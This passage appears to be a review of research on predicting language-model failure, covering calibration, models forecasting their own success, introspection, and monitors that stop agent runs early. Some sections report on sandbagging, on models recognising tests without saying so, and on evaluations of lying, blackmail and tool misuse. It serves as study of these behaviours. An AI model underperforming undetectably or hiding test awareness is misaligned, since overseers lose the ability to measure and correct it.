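A predictor can still rank answers well on a new dataset even when its probabilities are no longer accurate. Xiao and colleagues trained their general predictor only on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.896, about the same as the 0.895 of a predictor trained on TriviaQA. But its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA, so an alarm threshold chosen on MMLU could have been badly off. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

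### Monitoring unwritten reasoning

Probes and text classifiers did about equally well in Kirin's experiments, but text may become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect internal activity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

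Some tools turn a model's hidden states into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state, but training doesn't directly reward the description for being true. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so.

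Unlike a correctness probe, this method needs no labelled failures, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to label. But someone still has to check whether each description is accurate. Anthropic's team wants monitors mainly to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, rather than wrong answers, so the AUROCs of correctness probes are weak evidence of how well such monitors would work. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors has become more urgent.

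## Asking the model to predict its own success

A user only needs to send text to a language model to ask how likely it is to succeed at a task. The answer takes a few tokens and requires no repeated runs or access to the model's internal activity. How informative the answer can be depends partly on whether the user asks before or after the model attempts the task.

Before an attempt, the model has only the task to go on. We can ask it for its percentage chance of success, or have it choose between solving the task and passing it to a stronger system. This forecast can help decide whether to start, but like any score based on the question alone, it is the same for every attempt. After an attempt, the model can check its work and rate two answers to the same question differently. Others can check the same text too, and in Xiao and colleagues' experiments Qwen2.5-72B was better at judging Llama's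 answers than Llama was.

Researchers score both kinds of confidence with AUROC and overconfidence, the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate. Suppose a model solves half its tasks, and states a 95% chance of success on each task it solves and 90% on each task it fails. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it is overconfident by 42.5 percentage points.

### Forecasts on coding tasks

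In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models. The newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old. The others included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, Claude Opus 4 and earlier Sonnet models.

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench. The prompt told the model not to solve the task, warned that failing it later would be a very costly mistake, and asked only for the percentage chance that it would succeed. The model wrote the code in a separate run. They switched off hidden reasoning for this test because a reasoning model could solve a short task before giving its forecast.

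Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were not consistently less overconfident or better at ranking. In the Claude family, each more capable model was less overconfident, and ranking, measured by AUROC, seemed to improve, but most Claude models still ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

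The next experiment penalized overconfidence. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. It could accept or decline each contract, and accepted contracts earned $1 if the code passed the tests and cost $1 if it failed. With each decision, the model also stated its chance of success. It could see all its earlier contracts and their outcomes.

Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts allow $2^9$, or 512, different orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and they ran each order once. Half the contracts were therefore solvable. If a model accepts a share $s$ of the solvable tasks and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

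$$\text{profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}(s-f)$$

A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract, and a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing. A model that accepts 98% of the solvable tasks and 94% of the unsolvable ones earns 2 cents. If it becomes more cautious and accepts 70% and 30%, respectively, it earns 20 cents, even if it ranks the tasks no better.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly this way. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit had risen although its AUROC had not. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. After nine contracts, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%.

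Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions made sense given the stated chances. For each level of earnings, they looked for a confidence threshold that separated accepted from declined contracts, and the best threshold matched nearly all the decisions. A model indifferent to risk would accept anything above 50%, but these models were risk-averse and set higher thresholds. Suppose a model with no earnings yet has a threshold of 70%. At exactly 70% it is indifferent, so the value $u$ it places on each outcome satisfies

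$$0.7\,u(+1) + 0.3\,u(-1) = u(0)$$

Setting $u(0)$ to 0 and $u(+1)$ to 1 gives $u(-1) = -2.33$, so losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that the inflated estimates caused the poor results.

This is weaker evidence of rationality than it may seem. The analysis also required $u$ to rise with wealth, but any threshold between 0% and 100% guarantees that, so only the consistency of the thresholds was a real test. The model also wrote its percentage just before its decision, in the same reply, and may simply have followed that number. The result is still useful to users, because lowering the model's stated chances of success should improve its decisions.

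The contracts can't test self-knowledge, because every model had solved the solvable tasks and failed the unsolvable ones. For the two newest models, Barkan and colleagues replaced the tasks that broke this pattern. A model could therefore have earned the maximum just by predicting which tasks are hard for language models in general.

### Confidence after every step

Barkan and colleagues also used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes a reported problem in a real software project. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, for example to run a command. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call and again after submitting its fix. The researchers tested ten versions of OpenAI and Claude models, four of them with hidden reasoning switched on.

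All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, though the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks significantly better after submitting than after the first call. The models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

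The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence increased quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail. For example, if confidence starts at 60% for both groups, the groups are easy to tell apart when the first reaches 90% and the second 70%, but not once the second also reaches 90%. Some of the difference returned when several Sonnet models were asked to reflect on the submitted fix, so a review of finished work may be more informative than a late progress report.

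An estimate that changes during a task could reflect what has gone wrong on that attempt. But the AUROCs compare different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the estimate reflects a failing attempt or just a hard task.

### Training a model to recognise its limits

The models in the experiments above had no special training in forecasting. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) did train small open models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger model. They labelled each question by sampling five answers. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three right answers, because a guess is more likely to be correct.

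Yang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the correct decisions, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a short rationale and a decision, and receives a reward of +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Training can change the ability the model is supposed to predict, so after training they measured again what each model could solve. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions.

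| Training | Macro F1, mathematics | Ability kept | Macro F1, science | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Decisions only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Decisions with the model's own rationales | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Decisions with a stronger model's rationales | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Training the model to imitate decisions without rationales severely damaged its ability to solve problems, and its forecasts no longer matched what it could do. Reinforcement learning preserved problem-solving ability in all six models and gave the best forecasts in mathematics for each. In science, fine-tuning with rationales sometimes did as well or better.

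On mathematics, the trained forecast used only about 151 tokens and did slightly better than self-consistency (0.78) and semantic entropy (0.75), both computed over five complete answers. When Qwen3-4B declined some questions and a model with 235 billion parameters answered them instead, overall accuracy was 80%. Passing on the same number of questions at random gave 72%, and the larger model alone reached 86%. Engineers can apply the same idea to agents by training an agent's stated confidence against the final outcome of a long task.

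Much of the improvement may come from recognising the type of question. The mathematics test mixed school problems with much harder competition problems from two other benchmarks. Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each benchmark. This kept the number of questions the model chose to solve in each benchmark but changed which ones. Macro F1 fell by only 3.4 to 9.6 points. With shuffled decisions, Qwen3-4B would therefore still score at least 0.70, keeping roughly two thirds or more of its improvement from 0.51 to 0.80.

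Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether the remaining skill concerns the model's own ability. They estimated how often the trained Qwen models and OLMoE-1B-7B, a model from another developer, could solve each of 722 programming problems. They then calculated partial correlations, which remove the influence of a third quantity. A Qwen model's decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success rate when OLMoE's was held constant, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success rate when its own was held constant.

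These results are consistent with self-knowledge, but OLMoE's performance is a poor measure of how hard a problem is in general. OLMoE uses only about a billion parameters per token, and a problem it never solves might be easy or impossible for a stronger model. The same pattern could appear if the Qwen models' decisions tracked how hard a problem is for competent models in general, rather than for themselves in particular. Comparing each model with several others of similar strength would be a better test.

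### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) made that kind of comparison with twelve entries from six laboratories. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with reasoning on and with it off. Nine evaluations measured demographic bias, giving in to a user's pushback, accuracy on exam questions, exploiting a flawed scoring rule, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's policy, handing customers over to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

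Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the subjects of an exam, and each model has a measured rate of the behaviour in each condition. Blandfort and Pawar collected predictions of these rates and calculated their correlation with the measured rates. A high correlation means the predictor could tell in which conditions the behaviour was more common. They chose the settings on one part of the data and reported results on another.

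Two versions of the question, identical except for their subject, tested whether a model's answer was about itself. One asked what "you" would do, and the other asked about capable AI agents in general. Two other predictors used no information from the model being predicted: the average of the other models' predictions about themselves, and the average of the other models' measured behaviour.

| Predictor | All nine evaluations | Exam accuracy |
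|---|---|---|
| Model's report about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Model's prediction about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the items | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

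Showing a model the exact items improved its predictions, but asking it about itself did not. Larger models were not clearly better at this than smaller ones. Giving the model a record of its past behaviour also helped, but Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst, made better use of the same record (0.28 against 0.19).

The exam results matter most for predicting failure. They cover 57 subjects, 23 of them in the final test, with 20 questions per subject. When a model was shown the questions, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with its own accuracy and 0.40 with other models' accuracy, so it was mainly estimating how hard each subject was. In an earlier round, Blandfort and Pawar asked six models to predict their own and each other's accuracy by name, without showing them the questions. Llama 3.3's predictions about itself correlated at 0.07 with its accuracy, while the other five models'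 predictions about Llama correlated at 0.29 to 0.50.

However, there was very little self-knowledge for this test to detect, because the models mostly struggled with the same subjects. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to a model. Averaging over 20 questions also hides differences on individual questions. The pairs of models that Ashuach and colleagues studied had different outcomes on about a fifth of factual questions, so a model might be able to predict its own errors on particular questions even if its subject averages are similar to other models'. Their self-probes found a small amount of this model-specific information in hidden states.

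Models give more flattering answers when asked about "you" than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On the exams, they predicted higher accuracy for themselves, by 7 points when given only a description and by 2 points when shown the questions. When shown the questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points and that of AI agents in general by 5, so most of the overestimate was not specific to themselves. When given only a description, they underestimated both, which suggests that overconfidence also depends on how they are asked.

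### The case for introspection

A model might have access to its own states and still fail to use it when predicting its own success. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own responses, and trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second model predicted them, which they interpreted as privileged access.

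In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage without this fine-tuning. Their tasks included predicting a particular word of a future reply and the choice a model would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did ($p = 0.021$).

A model may predict its own behaviour simply by starting to compute its reply. If asked which word its answer would begin with, it can work out the answer and report the first word. This gives it information that another model lacks, but doesn't require it to represent anything about its own states. It also isn't enough to predict errors because, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, a model that can predict its own exam answer still has to judge whether the answer is right.

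Lindsey's experiments avoid this explanation by changing a model's internal activity while keeping the text the same. Some experiments asked models to name inserted concepts. In another, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model about it. The model usually said that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the activity pattern for bread before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to have compared the word with its earlier internal activity, although Lindsey describes all these abilities as highly unreliable.

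Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce a model's reports about its own internal activity in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled positions, inserted a concept's activity pattern at one position or none, and asked which position, if any, had changed. The model answered with its first token, so it couldn't infer the change from text it had already written.

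| Model | Correct position named | "None" when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The conditions were favourable, since Zou and colleagues tuned the strength and layer of the change and kept the 300 concepts that models located best. Llama also reported a change in more than a third of the trials where there was none.

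The reports depended on attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. A group of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported a change at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. Zou and colleagues copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with a change at one position, and the router heads' outputs from a run with a change at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

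### The case against

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that these findings don't establish introspection in a strong sense. In their view, that requires the model to have privileged access to its own state and to represent that state as a state. A program that prints "my activity was altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold could detect insertions reliably without meeting the second requirement.

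Singh and colleagues first tested studies in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own hidden states. In one study, the label reflected whether a model was influenced more by its own knowledge or by a contradictory statement in the prompt. A simple classifier that received only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. In another study, the labels came from a probe and followed the meaning of the sentences. When they trained the probe on random categories instead, to break the link with meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label. The models could therefore have succeeded in both studies by reading the input rather than their own hidden states.

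Lindsey's insertions pass the test of privileged access, but Singh and colleagues suggest that models may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they inserted nothing into the model's internal activity and instead told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real insertions above chance, also reported insertions in many of these trials. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, the models couldn't tell the two cases apart.

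Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their results leave open whether those models would do better. Zou and colleagues also have a partial reply. Their models could not find the right position when given random changes of the same size as the inserted concepts, so they were not simply reacting to any large disturbance. Zou and colleagues also count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the anomaly in the right way, so part of the dispute is about the definition of introspection.

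*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could control their internal states rather than report them. Each model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The score came from a probe of the model's own activity, but the model was not told this. The effects in four open models were small and inconsistent across datasets, so earlier reports of such control may have depended on targets the models could infer from the text.

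For predicting failure, whether a model can report the states that accompany its errors matters more than which definition is right. None of these experiments measured whether it can. If errors made a model's internal activity unusual, even a crude ability to detect unusual activity would be useful, but that activity may be ordinary when the model repeats a common misconception.

### Failures that are not inability

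A forecast of ability also assumes that the model will try, but a model could put less effort into some kinds of work without disclosing it. Suppose a model completes 50% of a set of coding tasks when the prompt describes them as one kind of project, and 40% of equally hard tasks when the prompt describes them as another.

An estimate of the tasks' difficulty would be about the same under both descriptions, so it couldn't reveal the drop. A single failure would be weak evidence of it, since this model fails half the tasks even when it tries. If the outcomes were independent, an evaluator would need roughly 390 tasks under each description for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

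Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence can expose one kind of deliberate underperformance, in which a model aims for a particular low score. Suppose a model aims for 50% and predicts that it could score 90%. It would try to answer five ninths of the questions correctly and fail the rest on purpose. If its real ability is 60%, it would score only 33%, which might look suspicious. But a model that just puts in less effort isn't aiming for a particular score, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of its own ability.

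Asking a model is not a dependable way to predict whether it will misuse tools under pressure. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models given only a description of the situation almost always predicted that they would never misuse the tools, regardless of their measured rate of misuse.

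## Predicting failure during a long task

An agent may work on a software bug for dozens of steps before anyone can test whether its repair works. A monitor is a failure predictor that follows the run and tries to forecast the result of that test. Judging each step separately wouldn't be enough, because an agent can recover from a wrong command, and a series of reasonable steps can still end in a failed repair. A longer run gives the monitor more evidence but costs more. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, report that one pass over the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified cost between 715 and 935 dollars for each of three frontier models in June 2026.

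### What stopping costs

Stopping a failing run saves the resources it would still have used, but stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes the resources already used. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) therefore count as waste the energy used by failed runs, by runs that would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them, and by the monitor itself. They separately report the share of successes lost.

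If the agent can try a stopped task again, we can work out when stopping lowers the expected cost of solving it. Suppose each run has a chance $p$ of success, all runs cost about the same, and stopping saves a share $s$ of that cost. The monitor stops a share $r$ of the failing runs and a share $f$ of the successful ones. The expected cost per solved task falls only if

$$\frac{r}{f} > \frac{1-sp}{s(1-p)}$$

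With $p$ at 0.5 and $s$ at 0.8, the monitor helps only if the share of failing runs it stops is more than 1.5 times the share of successful runs it stops. With $p$ at 0.9, the ratio has to exceed 3.5, because most runs would succeed if left alone. A monitor that stops 10% of failures and 5% of successes would help slightly in the first case and do harm in the second. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so stopping is somewhat more worthwhile than this formula suggests.

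A monitor that checks a run repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue. Together they let 98% continue if they stop the same successful runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones, so the monitor's overall false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the rates of the individual checks alone.

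The timing of the checks can also make a monitor look better than it is. Some studies test a monitor after a fixed fraction of the run, such as the first quarter, but nobody can locate that point until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor called Automata, which represents a run as a path through a small set of states. Its AUROC was 0.63 at the one-quarter point and 0.57 at a fixed turn that gave it a similar amount to read. Using only the run's final length as the predictor gave 0.61, so much of the difference probably came from information about when the run would end.

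### Two bugs and twenty runs

Even with properly timed checks, a monitor can score well without detecting anything about the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two bugs in Django, a web framework. The same agent tried each bug ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignored the runs and gave every attempt the failure rate of its bug, 0.1 for the easy one and 0.9 for the hard one, would score well.

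The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure is on the hard bug and the success on the easy one, so the predictor ranks the pair correctly. In one pair the reverse is true, and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 18, both attempts are on the same bug, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, even though the scores don't distinguish failing attempts from successful ones on either bug.

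Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call one model's attempts at one task a unit, and split the pooled AUROC into comparisons within and across units:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}} \qquad\qquad w = \frac{\sum_u P_u N_u}{\left(\sum_u P_u\right)\left(\sum_u N_u\right)}$$

$P_u$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of failures and successes in unit $u$, and $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same unit. The within-task AUROC, $A_{\text{within}}$, is the average of the units' AUROCs, weighted by each unit's number of pairs. In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18, $A_{\text{within}}$ is 0.50 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or 0.99.

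With more tasks, $w$ becomes tiny. If there were 250 bugs of each kind, only 4,500 of 6.25 million pairs, or 0.07%, would come from the same bug. If the comparisons across tasks stayed the same, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would then add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC. The pooled score is therefore almost useless for judging whether a monitor can separate two attempts at the same task.

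### Holding the task fixed

Measuring within-task AUROC requires repeated attempts at the same task by the same model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found such attempts in four public collections. Only sets of attempts with at least one success and one failure can contribute to the measurement.

| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Units with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 926 |
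| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1,741 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 500 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10,000 | 500 | 203 and 174 |

LiveClawBench covers ten kinds of assistant task, and the other three collections consist of programming tasks.

On the SWE-agent runs, a difficulty oracle scored each run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945. For the within-task AUROC, all of a model's attempts at a task were given the same average failure rate, so the oracle scored exactly 0.500. Such an oracle needs a record of past attempts, but simpler information can also predict failure well. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only the task's subject area and official difficulty level had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.732 to 0.752 for predictors that read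 the beginning of the run.

They then trained predictors on the first turns of each SWE-agent run, using features such as message lengths, errors, repeated actions and the text itself. No task appeared in both the training and test data.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Fewer than half of the runs lasted 20 turns, so the last row covers a different group of runs from the first. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked whether this explained the rise by following only runs that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On SWE-rebench, however, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from two to twenty turns, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67.

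Monitors built by other researchers did no better early on. The rebuilt Automata had a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to its published 0.799, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. On SWE-rebench, the monitor released by Shi and colleagues reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent acted. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500 at that point, 0.49 to 0.52 after one step, and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. Another released monitor, which learns what normal runs look like and flags departures, reached 0.55 to 0.57 late in the run.

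A model's internal activity might contain a warning that its visible behaviour doesn't. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on the activity of the two models in the last collection, after one, three, five and ten turns. The probes' average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. For Laguna, three measures of the amount of text and number of turns so far gave a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint, but a within-task AUROC of only about 0.50. The Laguna data were enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more for the early probes, but not a weaker signal, such as 0.53.

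These scores may be low partly because the outcome is still undecided. If two runs take the same sensible path for 30 steps and only then diverge, no monitor could tell them apart at step 5. This would also explain why the signal often grows as the run goes on.

The signal was stronger for weaker agents. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC correlated at −0.66 with model capability. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.490 and 0.444 for the two strongest. A weak agent may fail in visible ways, such as repeating a command that keeps returning the same error, while a stronger one may write a plausible fix whose faults appear only when someone runs the tests. The models also differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause.

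### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Someone with a fixed token budget and many tasks can use failure predictions to choose which tasks to attempt, much as a router chooses a model, or to stop attempts that seem to be failing. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these uses by replaying recorded runs. A policy picks a task, and the simulation draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, deducts the run's tokens from the budget and reveals its outcome. The score is the number of different tasks solved before the budget runs out.

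The simplest policy tries the tasks in turn. Another ranks them by a second model's success rate divided by the expected number of tokens, and tries the highest-ranked first. A third, called Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task and updates it after each success or failure. To choose a task, it draws one value from each range and picks the task with the highest drawn value per token. If the second model solved a task in eight of ten attempts, that task's starting range is centred on 75%.

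With a budget of two million tokens, Qwen solved 53 tasks when the policy took them in turn, 162 with Thompson sampling and 167 with the fixed ranking. A policy given Qwen's actual success rates in advance solved 173. The second model's record was a good guide because the two models' success rates on the 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86. On SWE-rebench, where the models and settings differed more, Thompson sampling did better with no prior information than with another model's record.

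The researchers replayed Laguna's runs on 250 tasks, with Automata deciding after five turns whether to stop each run. They chose its alarm threshold on a separate set of tasks. Stopping alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, depending on the budget, and was no better than going through the tasks in turn. Adding Automata to Thompson sampling lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, a difference indistinguishable from no effect.

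They then simulated monitors of different quality to find how accurate one must be to help. Adding a monitor to Thompson sampling started to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and 0.93 with five million. If the monitor's mistakes fell mostly on hard tasks, it needed an AUROC of about 0.90 to 1.00 to help. The early monitors they had tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor made no difference with budgets of two to ten million tokens, and helped only at 25 million.

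The inequality above suggests why the requirement is so strict. When a policy picks promising tasks, most runs succeed, so the monitor has few failures to catch and many chances to stop a run that would have succeeded. With a larger budget, the policy runs out of easy tasks and moves on to ones where failure is common.

These thresholds apply to a decision made after five turns by someone who wants to solve as many tasks as possible. A developer who needs one particular bug fixed can't switch to an easier one. The task-choosing policies in the comparison also used each task's known average cost, which a real user would have to estimate in advance.

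### Systems that report savings

Several groups report large savings from stopping agents early. Such savings are possible even if the within-task signal is weak, partly because some uses don't require a strong one.

Shi and colleagues stop runs early so that benchmarks need less computation. After each step, one classifier estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure. If either estimate is high enough, the run ends and the prediction replaces the test result. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the number of steps by 26%, and 95% of the predictions were correct. The agents' measured success rates changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and their ranking hardly changed. On two other benchmarks, the savings were 13% to 25% and the accuracy was 89% to 97%.

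The tests always used an agent that was missing from the training data, but that data included other agents' runs on the same tasks, so the classifiers could learn which tasks are hard. This is an advantage when estimating a benchmark score, since nobody needs the stopped run to succeed. The classifiers seem to use more than the task description. Removing features of the agent's behaviour reduced the savings from 26% to 16%, while removing the description made almost no difference. However, an agent's behaviour can itself reveal how hard a task is.

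Some runs contain clear evidence of how they will end. In one, an agent took 45 steps to repair a software library but made its only change to the source code at step 23. An observer with the reference solution could have declared success at that step.

Ruan and colleagues built a monitor that stops agents' runs early in normal use. It relies on linear probes, which they trained on the internal activity of three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in a crafting game called TextCraft and an online shopping simulation called WebShop. The monitor could stop a run after any of the first six rounds. With a target of keeping 90% of the successful runs, it reduced the number of generated tokens by 25% to 60%.

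They took particular care over false alarms, using separate sets of tasks to choose the thresholds, to divide the allowed false alarms among the rounds, and to measure the results. For a formal guarantee, they recommend a further test on new successful runs. If the monitor lets a share $\rho$ of successful runs continue, the chance that it stops none of $n$ new ones is $\rho^n$. Ruling out a share below 99% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 299 successful runs, even if the monitor stops none of them.

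None of these precautions removes the effect of difficulty. Splitting the data by task stops a probe from memorising individual tasks, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks look like. One probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. Each task was run four or eight times, but the AUROCs pool runs from all tasks, so this score could come from telling hard tasks from easy ones. The probes did save more than a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour. With a target of keeping 95% of successes, the probe for the smallest model on WebShop saved 42%, while the behaviour-based predictor saved 10%. But internal activity may also carry more information about difficulty, which could explain the larger savings.

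*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for stopping partway through a task. Its monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. The researchers collected 11 runs for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and kept 100 bugs for testing. They trained the monitor partly on pairs of one successful and one failed run on the same bug, at similar stages, so that it would learn to detect differences that the bug's difficulty can't explain. They also ran the tests on unfinished repairs and trained the monitor to estimate how many would pass. The monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps.

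The monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens used by Qwen3.6-27B, with a target of stopping no more than 5% of successful runs. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. Pham and colleagues' monitor, which uses token probabilities, output length and repetition, saved 12.5% when adapted to check every step. In their own tests on an agent running on a laptop, the original version cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% while losing less than 5% of successful runs.

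These savings also pool many tasks, and part of the monitor's predictive ability comes from the bug report. At a target false-alarm rate of 15%, the monitor caught 58% of the failing runs. It caught 45% without the agent's recent steps as input, and the step-counting rule caught 41%. The recent steps added 13 percentage points, though some of that gain may reflect difficulty that became visible only once the agent started work.

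Wang and colleagues also tested what to do after an alarm. A cold restart keeps nothing from the stopped run. Their alternative gives the new run the stopped run's code changes, which it can inspect, apply or discard, but none of its reasoning. The table shows 500 runs of Qwen3.6-27B at a target of 25% false alarms, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| After an alarm | Cold restart | Restart with saved changes |
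|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 114 | 114 |
| Of these, solved on restart | 23 | 33 |
| Successful runs stopped | 80 | 80 |
| Of these, failed on restart | 22 | 7 |
| Net change in bugs solved | +1 | +26 |

Restarting with the saved changes raised the share of bugs solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% for a cold restart. More than half of the difference came from runs that would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them by mistake, since the new run could usually recover their work. Saving the changes therefore makes false alarms much less harmful, so a monitor can be less accurate and still be useful. Restarting with the saved changes used 44% more tokens than running each task once, while cold restarts used 18% more.

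It is less clear how much the improvement depends on the monitor's predictions. Wang and colleagues did not compare their system with one that restarts the same number of runs at random and also keeps the changes those runs had made. Starting again with an earlier draft to check might help even if the alarms predicted failure poorly. The advantage over cold restarts was also smaller for the other two models they tested, and not statistically significant for either alone.

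### Rewarding accurate forecasts

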